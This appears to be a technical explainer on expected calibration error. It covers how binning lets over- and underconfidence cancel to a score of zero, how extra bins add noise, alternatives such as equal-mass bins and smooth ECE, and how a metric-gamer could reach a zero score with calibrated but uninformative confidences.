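# How binning can bring expected calibration error to zero, and what smooth ECE repairs

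## What calibration error measures and how bins are used to estimate it

Expected calibration error (ECE) is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how far a predictor's probabilities are from how often its predictions come true. Machine-learning researchers nearly always estimate it by sorting predictions into bins, which are intervals of probability, and comparing the average probability in each bin with the fraction of its predictions that came true. Smooth ECE, a variant from 2024, replaces the bins with weighted averages over neighbouring predictions.

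A weather forecaster is calibrated if her stated probabilities match how often it rains. On the days when she gives a 70% chance of rain, it should rain about 70% of the time, and the same match should hold for her 10% days, her 40% days and the rest. If it rained on only 50% of the 70% days, she was overconfident at that level; if it rained on 90% of them, she was underconfident.

A single day's outcome cannot show whether a forecast is calibrated. A 70% forecast of rain is off by 0.3 if it rains and by 0.7 if it stays dry, and only a forecast of 0 or 1 can match one outcome exactly. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, contrasts this with ten predictions at 0.7 of which seven come true. The group is perfectly calibrated even though every prediction in it is off.

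### From answers to pairs

A classifier that sorts pictures into cats, dogs and toads outputs three probabilities for each picture. This output is usually simplified by keeping only the highest probability, as the model's confidence, and recording whether the corresponding class is correct. Each picture then becomes a pair (f, y), where f is the confidence, between 0 and 1, and y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (2021) presents this as relabelling the data, for any number of classes, so that the new label is 1 wherever the top class matches the true class.

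The reduction loses information. Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, imagines two models deciding whether a picture contains a person, an animal or no creature. If both give "no creature" the same top probability, they yield the same pair, even if one puts most of the remaining probability on a person and the other on an animal. That difference would matter in a self-driving car. Stricter definitions test each class's probability separately, or the whole list of probabilities at once. The top-answer version is the most common, according to Lane's review.

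Pairs of confidence and correctness also work for language models, which answer in free text. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, observe that the standard metrics need only a confidence and a judgement of correctness for each answer. The judgement can come from an exact match with a reference answer or from running a program's tests. The confidence can come from the probabilities the model assigns to the words of its answer, or from asking it to state a percentage. The same model can be well calibrated on one of these confidence measures and badly calibrated on the other. For an open-ended essay with many acceptable versions, there is no agreed definition yet of either confidence or correctness.

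### Exact ECE, and why the data do not show it

Among all the predictions a model makes with confidence f, some fraction is correct. Write E[y | f] for that fraction, the true accuracy at that confidence. Perfect calibration means that E[y | f] = f at every confidence the model uses. Exact ECE is the average size of the departure:

ECE = E | E[y | f] − f |

The inner average is over outcomes at one confidence, and the outer average is over confidences, weighted by how often the model uses each. Suppose a model answers a hundred questions. It gives fifty answers a confidence of 0.9 and gets forty of them right, and it gives the other fifty a confidence of 0.4 and gets twenty right. If we treat these frequencies as the true accuracies, the gap is 0.1 for half the answers and zero for the other half, so the ECE is 0.05.

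Counting worked there because many answers shared each confidence. Most classifiers output values such as 0.7312 and 0.7318, and hardly any value occurs twice. The accuracy at 0.7312 then rests on one answer and can only be 0 or 1. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model's confidences are all very close to 0.7 but never repeat. Computed value by value, the gap is about 0.3 for seven answers in ten and about 0.7 for the other three, which averages to 0.42 even though the true calibration error is zero. More answers do not help, since each has a new confidence value.

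No other calculation avoids this problem without further assumptions. In *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026) consider any procedure that computes an upper bound on exact ECE from n predictions, where the bound is guaranteed to hold with probability at least 1 − δ for every possible distribution of the data. They prove that if the confidences vary continuously, so that no single value has positive probability, the bound must be at least the average of |y − f|, again with probability at least 1 − δ. In the example above, that means a bound of at least 0.42, however large the sample.

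The proof compares two settings that cannot be distinguished from a sample. In the first, the n predictions are drawn from the true distribution. In the second, a very large fixed population of M cases is drawn from that distribution, and the n predictions are then sampled from the population. Each confidence in the population belongs to one case with one settled outcome, so the population's exact ECE is the average of |y − f|. But a sample of n almost never includes the same case twice (the probability is at most n(n − 1)/2M), and without repeats it has the same distribution as a sample from the first setting. A bound that is valid in both settings must therefore be large in both. Ruling out the fixed population requires an assumption, such as that accuracy changes only gradually with confidence.

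### The binned estimate, step by step

Binning changes the target. It pools predictions of similar confidence and compares the pool's average confidence with its accuracy. The recipe starts by cutting the range from 0 to 1 into intervals, usually of equal width. Then, for each interval, one computes the mean confidence and the accuracy of the predictions that fall into it, takes the absolute gap between them, and multiplies by the interval's share of all predictions. The sum of these products is the binned ECE:

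binned ECE = Σ (number in bin / n) × | accuracy in bin − mean confidence in bin |

The calculation below uses ten invented predictions and five bins. Each bin excludes its lower edge and includes its upper edge, so a confidence of exactly 0.8 would fall in the bin from 0.6 to 0.8.

| Bin | Confidences and outcomes | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Share | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
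| 0 to 0.2 | none | – | – | – | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.30 wrong, 0.36 correct | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.2 | 0.034 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.48 wrong, 0.56 correct | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.004 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.66 correct, 0.72 wrong, 0.78 correct | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.016 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 0.88 correct, 0.94 wrong, 0.97 correct | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.3 | 0.079 |

The last column adds up to 0.133. More than half of that comes from the top bin, where the model was 93% confident on average but got two out of three answers right.

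A reliability diagram plots the same table. Each occupied bin becomes a point, with mean confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis, and a diagonal line marks where the two are equal. The point for the lowest occupied bin, at (0.33, 0.50), is above the diagonal, which indicates underconfidence, while the point for the top bin, at (0.93, 0.67), is well below it, which indicates overconfidence. The vertical distance from a point to the diagonal is that bin's gap, and binned ECE is the average of these distances weighted by the bins' shares. The points do not show the shares, so many authors include a histogram of confidences. Lane advises placing each point at the bin's mean confidence rather than its midpoint. The top bin's midpoint is 0.9, and plotting its point there would shrink the gap from 0.26 to 0.23.

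Ten predictions can illustrate the calculation but are far too few to judge a model. Using ten bins instead of five leaves most occupied bins with a single prediction and raises the binned ECE from 0.133 to 0.373. With plenty of data, the estimate becomes a reliable guide to the binned ECE of the whole population. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that, for bins fixed in advance, the population value is below the estimate plus √(2 ln(1/δ)/n) with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the distribution. For 10,000 predictions and δ = 0.05, that margin is 0.024. No comparable bound exists for exact ECE, and this one does not apply to it, because overconfident and underconfident predictions in the same bin can offset each other.

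### Where the practice came from

Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*, trace the practice of binning forecasts to reliability tables that the meteorologist Cleve Hallenbeck published in 1920, which later authors turned into diagrams. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, sorted 85 rain forecasts into five classes of stated probability, compared each class with the observed frequency of rain, and concluded that the forecaster should adjust his scale.

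Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht introduced the name and formula for expected calibration error in 2015, in *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning*. They had devised a method of recalibration, which adjusts a trained model's probabilities, and needed a way to compare it with other methods. Their tasks had two classes, so they sorted predictions into ten bins and measured the gap in each bin between the predicted probability of the positive class and how often that class occurred. They reported the weighted average gap as the expected calibration error and the largest gap as the maximum calibration error.

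*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) applied the formula to the top answer of a many-class network and made it the paper's main measure. It compared LeNet, a small, older image network with five layers, with a 110-layer ResNet on the same hundred-class task. LeNet's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. ResNet was more accurate, but its confidence was well above its accuracy. The finding led to a surge of work on calibration. Lane counts 82 major metrics, with roughly ten new ones a year since 2017.

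Binned ECE is still the default, though the number of bins varies from paper to paper. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026), on confidence estimates for language models, uses ten equal-width bins, while *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) uses fifteen. The measure is less common outside the specialist literature. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for recent releases in nine model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results in any of them.

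### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Calibration does not measure how well a predictor separates one case from another. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe two perfectly calibrated predictors, one that outputs the true probability for each case and one that always outputs the overall average. If it rains on 60% of days in a town, a forecaster who announces a 60% chance of rain every morning is the second kind. Her forecast matches the long-run frequency but doesn't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be dry.

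Resolution measures how much accuracy varies with confidence. It is the average, over all predictions, of the squared difference between the accuracy at each prediction's confidence and the base rate, which is the overall fraction of correct answers. The 60% forecaster has zero resolution. In the example of a hundred answers, the base rate is 0.6 and the two accuracies are 0.8 and 0.4, so the resolution is 0.2² = 0.04. Relabelling every 0.9 as 0.8 would make the model perfectly calibrated but leave its resolution at 0.04. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert state the general rule that statistical correction can always repair reliability, their word for calibration, but cannot improve resolution.

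The Brier score responds to both properties. It is the mean of (f − y)², so lower is better, and it needs no bins. (Brier's original version sums over all the classes and runs from 0 to 2; for two classes it is exactly double the modern one, and some papers still use it.) When confidences take a limited set of values, the score splits into parts that Allan Murphy identified in 1973:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

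Reliability here is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy. It is closely related to ECE and is zero under perfect calibration. Uncertainty is the base rate times one minus the base rate, so it depends only on the questions and answers, not on the model's confidences. For the hundred answers, the sum is 0.005 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.205.

Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives the terms a more concrete interpretation. Replacing each confidence with the accuracy observed at that confidence lowers the Brier score from 0.205 to 0.200, and this drop is the reliability term. Replacing every confidence with the base rate instead gives a score of 0.240, which is the uncertainty term. The resolution term is the difference between 0.240 and 0.200. If the confidences have to be binned first, the three terms no longer combine to give the exact Brier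 score, because confidences also vary within each bin. For the ten predictions in the table, they give 0.261, while the actual Brier score is 0.250.

Brier wanted a score that gave forecasters no reason to report anything other than what they believed. Statisticians now call such a score a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is best when the forecaster reports the true probability. The Brier score has this property. If the true probability is p and the forecaster reports x, the expected score is p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x², which equals p(1 − p) + (x − p)². Only the last term depends on x, and it is zero only when x = p.

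Log loss is the other common proper scoring rule. The loss for each prediction is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened, so a correct answer at 0.9 has a loss of 0.105 and a wrong one at 0.9 has a loss of 2.303. A wrong answer given with complete certainty has an infinite loss. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) compares several sets of solar-flare forecasts. One set from the Korean Space Weather Agency had a better Brier score than one from Trinity College Dublin, 0.184 against 0.193, but its log loss was infinite, against Dublin's 0.587. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) establishes that every proper score, including log loss, splits into reliability, resolution and uncertainty.

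AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not measure calibration. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 1 means that every correct answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 is the expected value when confidence is unrelated to correctness. The 60 correct and 40 wrong answers among the hundred form 2,400 pairs. The correct answer has higher confidence in 1,200 pairs and ties in 1,000, so the AUROC is (1,200 + 500)/2,400, or 0.71. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so changing the 0.9s to 0.8 or 0.99 changes the ECE but leaves the AUROC at 0.71.

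## How errors inside one bin cancel to a score of zero

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 700 right. A coin flip sets its confidence in each answer to either 0.62 or 0.78. If each confidence is assigned to 500 answers, 350 of them correct, accuracy is 0.70 at both values. The model is underconfident by 0.08 on half of its answers and overconfident by 0.08 on the other half, so its exact ECE is 0.08.

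Its binned ECE depends on whether a bin edge happens to fall between 0.62 and 0.78:

| Number of bins | Occupied bin | Answers | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five | 0.6 to 0.8 | 1,000 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| Ten | 0.6 to 0.7 | 500 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Ten | 0.7 to 0.8 | 500 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

With five bins, all the answers land in the same bin and their mean confidence equals their accuracy, so the score is zero through within-bin cancellation. The reliability diagram is a single point on the diagonal. Ten bins have an edge at 0.7, which separates the two halves and raises the score to the full 0.08. The position of the edges matters more here than the number of bins. Three, four or six equal-width bins also give 0.08, while two give zero again.

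Real coin flips would rarely split exactly 500 to 500. A typical imbalance shifts the mean confidence by about 0.002, which would raise the five-bin score from zero to about 0.002. Smooth ECE, which has no bin edges, is about 0.063 for the even split. A model that gave every answer a confidence of 0.70 would also score zero with five bins, but that score would be accurate because the model is calibrated.

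### Binning can only lower the score

Assume for the moment that there is unlimited data, so that the accuracy in each bin is the true one. The error at a single confidence f is E[y | f] − f, which is positive where the model is underconfident and negative where it is overconfident. For any one bin,

| E[y − f | bin] | = | E[ E[y | f] − f | bin ] | ≤ E[ | E[y | f] − f | | bin ]

The equality holds because a bin's overall gap is the average of the errors at the confidences inside it. The inequality holds because, by Jensen's inequality, the absolute value of an average is never larger than the average of the absolute values. Multiplying both sides by each bin's share of the predictions and summing over the bins gives binned ECE on the left and exact ECE on the right, so binned ECE is never larger than exact ECE for any choice of bins. Angelopoulos and colleagues give this proof for ECE, and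 *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) proves the same for the squared error and other powers.

Within a bin, let O be the total overconfidence and U the total underconfidence, each weighted by the share of predictions it affects. The bin contributes O + U to exact ECE but only |O − U| to binned ECE, so binning reduces its contribution by twice the smaller of O and U. In the coin-flip example, O and U are both 0.04, so the bin contributes 0.08 to exact ECE and nothing to the five-bin score.

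The two measures are therefore equal if and only if the smaller amount is zero in every bin, meaning that the error never changes sign inside a bin. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2019) proves this condition and calls the cancellation "internal compensation". If a model is never underconfident, even a single bin gives the exact ECE. For the hundred answers in the previous section, the model was overconfident at 0.9 and calibrated at 0.4, so a single bin gives 0.65 − 0.60 = 0.05, the exact ECE.

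Cancellation is less of a concern for a raw network that is overconfident at every confidence level than for a recalibrated one. Recalibration removes the overall overconfidence, and the remaining error is more likely to be positive at some confidence levels and negative at others.

### How large the hidden error can be

For any fixed set of bins, Kumar and colleagues construct a data distribution with a binned calibration error of zero and a true calibration error of at least 0.49.

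In this construction, a model's confidences are spread evenly between 0.49 and 0.51. Ten equal-width bins have an edge at 0.5, so half of the predictions fall in the bin below it and half in the bin above. The mean confidence in the lower bin is 0.495. The lowest 49.5% of the predictions in that bin, with confidences from 0.49 to just under 0.495, are all correct and the rest are wrong, so the bin's accuracy is also 0.495. In the upper bin, where the mean confidence is 0.505, the lowest 50.5% of the predictions are correct and the rest are wrong. The gap between accuracy and mean confidence is zero in both bins, so the binned ECE is zero. But at each individual confidence the accuracy is either 1 or 0, so the model is off by at least 0.49 everywhere, and its exact ECE is about 0.50.

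If a narrow bin has mean confidence p and accuracy p, the hidden error is largest when a fraction p of its answers are certain to be right and the rest are certain to be wrong. The error is then about 2p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.5 when p = 0.5 and is only 0.18 at p = 0.9. A wide bin can hide a larger error. If half of the answers have confidence 0 and are all correct, and the other half have confidence 1 and are all wrong, putting them in a single bin gives a binned ECE of zero, although the exact ECE is 1.

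A trained network is unlikely to behave like this construction, where accuracy drops from 1 to 0 within a hundredth of a point of confidence. But even with unlimited data, a binned score of zero gives no useful upper bound on exact ECE unless we make an assumption about how quickly accuracy can change with confidence.

A moderately large number of bins does not remove the problem either. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe cases spread evenly along a line, with the middle half all positive and the outer quarters all negative. The predicted probability rises slightly from one end to the other. If it rises from 0.48 to 0.52, two bins give a binned ECE of 0.01, against an exact ECE of 0.5. Fifty equal-width bins still give 0.01, because their edges at 0.48, 0.50 and 0.52 split the predictions into the same two groups, while a hundred bins give 0.5.

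### More bins bring more noise

With unlimited data, using more bins would be the right answer. Kumar and colleagues show that splitting existing bins can only raise the binned error towards the true error. They also recalibrated VGG16, an image network, on 20,000 images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and measured its calibration on 25,000 others. With 15 bins the root-mean-square calibration error was around 0.02, and with more bins it was at least twice as high. ECE also rose with the number of bins, but the ECE results on a smaller set of test images were inconclusive.

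Splitting a bin can never lower the score on any data set, because the inequality above also applies to sample averages. Ten equal-width bins, for example, always score at least as high as five. A higher score therefore does not prove that the extra bins have revealed hidden error. If no hidden error remains, any increase comes from chance variation.

The size of this effect can be calculated. Take a perfectly calibrated model whose confidences are all close to 0.7, test it on 1,000 answers, and choose B bins so that each contains the same number of answers, m = 1,000/B. The fraction correct in a bin varies around 0.7 with a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3/m). For a bell curve, the average distance from the centre is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times the standard deviation. Every bin has the same expected gap, and the shares add up to one, so

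expected binned ECE ≈ √(2/π) × √(0.21 × B/1,000)

With ten bins of 100 answers, the standard deviation is 0.046 and the expected score is 0.037. These rise to 0.145 and 0.116 with a hundred bins of ten answers. (Using exact binomial probabilities instead of the bell curve gives expected scores of 0.036 and 0.112.) The model's true calibration error is zero in both cases, yet with a hundred bins it gets a worse score than the coin-flip model gets with ten.

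In this formula, B is the number of bins that contain answers. If the same confidences all fell in one of ten equal-width bins, B would be 1 and the expected score would be about 0.012.

The noise raises the score because taking the absolute value of each bin's gap can keep chance errors in opposite directions from cancelling. The effect is largest when the true gaps are small. If a bin's true gap is 0.2 and chance moves it up or down by 0.05, the measured gap is 0.25 or 0.15, and the average is still 0.2. If the true gap is zero, the measured gap is 0.05 either way, so the average is 0.05 too. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, confirmed this with simulated models whose true error they could compute. The upward bias was largest for perfectly calibrated models, so calibration becomes harder to measure as calibration improves.

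Angelopoulos and colleagues show that, for every distribution, the estimate from n predictions in K bins is on average at least the binned ECE of the whole population and exceeds it by at most √(K/n). For 1,000 predictions, that limit is 0.10 with ten bins and 0.32 with a hundred. The values of 0.037 and 0.116 above are well below these limits.

### Balancing the two errors

Cancellation within bins lowers binned ECE and sampling noise raises it, so the estimate can fall below or above the exact value. Roelofs and colleagues found that the direction of the error depends on the model, the amount of data and the number of bins. In their simulations, the number of bins that gave the least bias grew with the sample size.

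Hanada and Futami (2026) describe the trade-off in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, assuming that the calibration error changes by at most a fixed multiple of any change in confidence. With M equal-width bins and n answers, the error from binning is then of order 1/M and the error from sampling is of order √(M/n). The two balance when M grows like the cube root of n, and the total error then shrinks like one over the cube root of n. Leaving out the constants, that means about ten bins for 1,000 answers and a hundred for a million. Cutting the total error to a tenth takes a thousand times as much data.

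The argument here depends heavily on the smoothness assumption. The coin-flip model satisfies it, since its error goes from +0.08 to −0.08 over a distance of 0.16, but Kumar and colleagues' construction violates it, because accuracy there jumps from 1 to 0. Nobody can check the assumption from the data alone, and the best number of bins depends on how smooth the error is.

Another approach is to estimate the noise and subtract it. For squared calibration error, Kumar and colleagues use a simple formula from meteorology. It subtracts a(1 − a)/(m − 1) from each bin's squared gap, where a is the bin's accuracy and m is the number of answers in it. They prove that the number of answers needed for a reasonable estimate then grows with the square root of the number of bins, instead of with the number of bins.

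ECE has no such formula, so the correction is estimated by simulation. The method draws new accuracies for each bin from a normal distribution centred on the observed accuracy, calculates the average rise in the score, and subtracts it from the original score. In tests on two image datasets, the corrected estimates were much closer to the value from the full data than the uncorrected ones were, especially with many bins or few answers.

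The correction removes only part of the bias where the bias is worst. For the calibrated model near 0.7, the observed gaps already consist entirely of noise. Adding an equal amount of noise multiplies their average size by √2, so the method subtracts only 41% of the score, which falls from 0.037 to about 0.021 with ten bins and from 0.116 to 0.068 with a hundred. Subtracting noise also doesn't fix the cancellation of errors within a bin, because the method still estimates the binned ECE.

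Another approach is to keep the ECE as it is and estimate what a calibrated model would have scored. Khan and Misri (2026), in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, do this for Laya, a model that reads a text and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. For each type of question, they kept Laya's confidences, randomly marked each answer correct with probability equal to its confidence, and computed the ECE. They repeated this 300 times and took the 95th percentile as the level that chance alone could plausibly reach. It was 0.052 for a group of 681 questions and 0.195 for a group of 25. Laya's actual ECE on the group of 25 was 0.154, which looks bad but is within the range of chance.

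### Equal-mass bins and the monotone sweep

Equal-width bins work poorly for neural networks because most of a network's confidences tend to be close to 1. Ding and colleagues trained a 100-layer image network that was right about 95% of the time and gave most of its answers a confidence above 0.98. In the bin from 0.9 to 1, mean confidence and accuracy differed by only 2.15 percentage points. Yet only half of the answers with confidence between 0.90 and 0.91 were correct. Ding and colleagues list this dilution as a separate problem from cancellation. Exact ECE would also give those few answers little weight, because it too is an average. But the reliability diagram also fails to show them.

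Equal-mass binning sorts the answers by confidence and divides them into groups of equal size. The bins are narrower where answers are plentiful, and none is nearly empty. On the coin-flip model, two equal-mass bins separate the 0.62s from the 0.78s and recover the full error of 0.08. With three bins, the middle one contains equal numbers of both, so its errors cancel and the score falls to 0.053.

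Ding and colleagues object that equal-mass bins become very wide where answers are sparse and needlessly narrow where they are dense. They instead size each bin so that its width equals the margin of error on its accuracy, at 80% confidence. A bin 0.1 wide then needs about 41 answers, and one 0.02 wide needs about 1,030. On their image networks, this produced 13 to 21 bins on average and slightly higher scores than ten equal-width bins did.

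Roelofs and colleagues use a monotone sweep to choose the number of bins from the data. They assume that a sensible model's true accuracy should rise with its confidence, so if accuracy drops from one bin to the next, the bins are probably so thin that the drop is noise. The sweep starts with two bins and adds one at a time until such a drop appears. It then reports the binned error for the last number of bins without a drop.

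To test the sweep, they fitted smooth curves to the confidences and accuracies of ten image networks, generated artificial data from the curves, and compared the estimates with the true error. The sweep was less biased than the standard method with 15 bins. However, every fitted curve rose steadily with confidence, so the test covered only cases with the property the sweep relies on.

The coin-flip model's true accuracy is the same at every confidence level, so in about half of real runs, the answers at 0.78 are by chance less accurate than those at 0.62. When that happens, the sweep stops as soon as a bin edge separates the two values, goes back to a setting that pools them, and reports an error close to zero. The sweep is most likely to merge the bins that would have revealed the error when confidence has no connection to correctness.

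### How far bin choice moves published scores

In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked GPT-5.2 to state its confidence from 0 to 100 on 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They write that ECE differs by up to about 13% between 10 and 20 bins, but in their table it rises by 24%, from 0.082 with 10 bins to 0.095 with 15 and 0.102 with 20. With ten equal-mass bins, ECE was 0.051, half the 20-bin score for the same answers and confidences.

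GPT-5.2 gave only 23 different confidence values on these questions, and the three most common made up 83% of its answers. So a small shift in a bin edge can move hundreds of answers into a different bin at once.

Binning is barely necessary here because so many answers share each confidence value. Twenty equal-width bins nearly separate the values, since the bin edges and nearly all of the model's confidences are multiples of 0.05. The twenty-bin score, 0.102, is therefore probably the closest of the four to the exact ECE.

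In Dai and Wang's main comparison, GPT-5.2 had the lowest ECE when it stated its confidence on a scale from 0 to 20, a higher ECE on a scale from 0 to 50, and the highest on the usual scale from 0 to 100. The order was the same with 10, 15 and 20 bins.

Khan and Misri made a similar check in November 2026. They computed ECE separately for four types of question, averaged the four scores, and repeated this under five binning rules. They did this for Laya's original confidences and for two kinds of recalibration, each fitted separately for each type of question. Temperature scaling sharpens or softens all the probabilities with a single number, while isotonic regression maps confidence to accuracy with a step function that never decreases.

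| Confidences | 5 equal-width | 10 equal-width | 15 equal-width | 20 equal-width | 10 equal-mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.133 | 0.143 | 0.149 | 0.156 | 0.141 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.096 | 0.108 | 0.111 | 0.116 | 0.105 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.065 | 0.073 | 0.085 | 0.090 | 0.091 |

The three sets of confidences rank in the same order in every column. But going from 5 to 20 equal-width bins raises the score of the original confidences by 17% and that of the temperature-scaled ones by 38%. This fits the finding that noise affects the scores of well-calibrated models most. Temperature scaling leads isotonic regression by 0.035 with ten equal-width bins, but by only 0.014 with ten equal-mass bins.

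A ranking that holds under different bins can still change with how the data are split. Khan and Misri fitted each recalibration on part of the data and tested it on the rest. When they repeated this with ten random splits, isotonic regression averaged 0.074 and temperature scaling 0.078, the reverse of their order in the table.

In other work, the choice of estimator did change the ranking. Roelofs and colleagues compared three recalibration methods on ten image networks, and replacing the usual 15 bins with their sweep changed the preferred method for three of the ten networks. Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues had already reported in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) that binning choices can change the ranking of recalibration methods.

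### Cancellation between groups of questions

Errors can also cancel between types of question that receive the same confidence. Laya was overconfident on questions with twelve options, with a mean confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.72. On questions with three to five options it was slightly underconfident, with a mean confidence of 0.63 and an accuracy of 0.69. Its ECE was 0.073 when all 1,065 questions were pooled into ten bins, but the average of the separate ECEs for the four question types was 0.143.

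Cancellation accounts for only part of that difference. The average of 0.143 gives the group of 25 questions as much weight as the group of 681, while weighting each group by its size gives 0.107. About half of the difference therefore comes from cancellation and the extra noise in smaller groups, and the rest comes from the equal weighting.

Finer bins may not expose this kind of cancellation. A model might answer equal numbers of two types of question, all with a confidence of 0.8, and get 70% of one type and 90% of the other right. Overall, 80% of its answers are correct. Even exact ECE is then zero, because it groups answers only by confidence, not by question type.

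The cancellation can still cause problems in practice. When Khan and Misri fitted one temperature to all of Laya's answers, the pooled ECE rose from 0.073 to 0.173 because the two main groups needed corrections in opposite directions. Fitting a separate temperature for each question type lowered it to 0.039.

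## What zero error leaves open when confidence is spread over many bins

Binned ECE can also be zero without any cancellation, when the confidence is calibrated. Even then, it doesn't measure how well the confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 700 right, and three calibrated estimators assign confidence to those answers. A constant estimator gives every answer 0.7. A two-level estimator gives 0.5 to 500 answers, 250 of them correct, and 0.9 to the other 500, 450 of them correct. An oracle, which has access to the truth, gives 1 to every correct answer and 0 to every wrong one.

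| Estimator | Occupied bins, out of ten | ECE | Resolution | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Two-level | 2 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.74 |
| Oracle | 2 | 0 | 0.21 | 0 | 1 |

Accuracy equals confidence at every value the estimators use, so ECE is zero for any choice of bins. The uncertainty term is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 in all three rows, so with no calibration error the Brier score is 0.21 minus the resolution. ECE can therefore be zero whether the confidence values give no information about which answers are right, complete information, or anything in between.

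*Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) gives an example of the opposite case, where it rains every other day. A forecaster who announces 75% before each wet day and 25% before each dry day separates wet days from dry ones perfectly, but each forecast is off by 0.25. Her Brier score is 0.0625, which is better than the 0.25 of a calibrated forecaster who always announces 50%.

In real data, too, better-calibrated confidence can have lower resolution. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compares three kinds of confidence on the same 842 questions. Confidence that the models stated in words had the lowest ten-bin ECE (0.033) and the lowest resolution (0.032), while agreement among ten sampled answers had the highest of both (0.068 and 0.064).

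### An uninformative confidence has to stay in one bin

In the table, both estimators that occupy two bins have some resolution. With unlimited data, a confidence that spreads its answers over several bins and matches the accuracy in each cannot be uninformative, meaning statistically independent of whether the answer is correct.

If confidence is independent of correctness, the accuracy in every occupied bin is the base rate, b. If binned ECE is also zero, the mean confidence in each occupied bin equals the accuracy there, so it is also b. The mean confidence in a bin lies within that bin's interval, so every occupied bin must contain b. Bins do not overlap, so only one of them can contain b, and all the answers are in it.

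Two neighbouring bins can have the same mean confidence only in the trivial case where every confidence in them is identical. This can happen with equal-mass binning, which may divide identical confidences among several bins, such as ten bins that all contain only 0.7.

The conclusion requires both independence and zero error. The two-level estimator is a counterexample if independence is dropped. If zero error is dropped, a random number between 0 and 1 is a counterexample, since it is uninformative and fills all ten bins, but has an ECE of 0.29 at a base rate of 0.7. The conclusion also concerns bins, not single values, so the uninformative coin-flip confidences of 0.62 and 0.78 score zero when they share a bin. Exact ECE rules this out because, for an uninformative confidence, it equals the average distance between the confidence and b. It is therefore zero only if practically every answer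 gets a confidence of b.

Zero error across several bins implies some resolution, because each bin's accuracy equals its mean confidence and those means differ. The resolution is at least the variance of the means, weighted by the bins' shares of the answers, but that minimum can be tiny. Suppose half of the answers have a confidence and an accuracy of 0.699, and the other half have 0.701 for both. With a bin edge at 0.7, the two halves fall in different bins and the ECE is zero, but the resolution is one millionth and the AUROC is 0.501.

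A similar argument holds when the score is small but not zero. If confidence is uninformative, binned ECE is the average distance between the bins' mean confidences and the base rate b. An ECE of 0.02 would then mean that at most a tenth of the answers are in bins whose mean confidence is 0.2 or more away from b. If ECE is low but the bins' mean confidences are spread much more widely than this, confidence and correctness can't be independent.

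When confidences span a narrow range, zero error in a finite sample rules out very little. Suppose 500 answers are given a confidence of 0.69 and 500 a confidence of 0.71 by coin flip, and the true accuracy is 0.70 for both groups. Chance alone makes the observed accuracy in each group vary by about 0.02, so it would not be unusual to observe accuracies of 0.69 and 0.71, which match the confidences exactly and give zero error.

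### Mixing right and wrong answers on purpose

In the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) point out that someone who knows only a model's overall accuracy can game ECE with the constant estimator, without any labelled examples. This works because ECE is not a proper scoring rule. They warn that people could exploit this to win competitions. In *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, Chidambaram and Ge (2024) turn the same trick into a working recalibration method to show how well it scores.

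A reliability diagram would expose the constant estimator because it would show only one point. Someone who knows which answers are right can produce a more convincing diagram. She gives 250 right answers and 250 wrong ones a confidence of 0.5, and the remaining 450 right answers and 50 wrong ones a confidence of 0.9. This is the two-level estimator from the table. She can get five levels by making groups of 200 answers at 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, with 100, 120, 140, 160 and 180 right answers in them. Any set of levels works as long as the number of right answers each group needs is whole and these numbers add up to 700.

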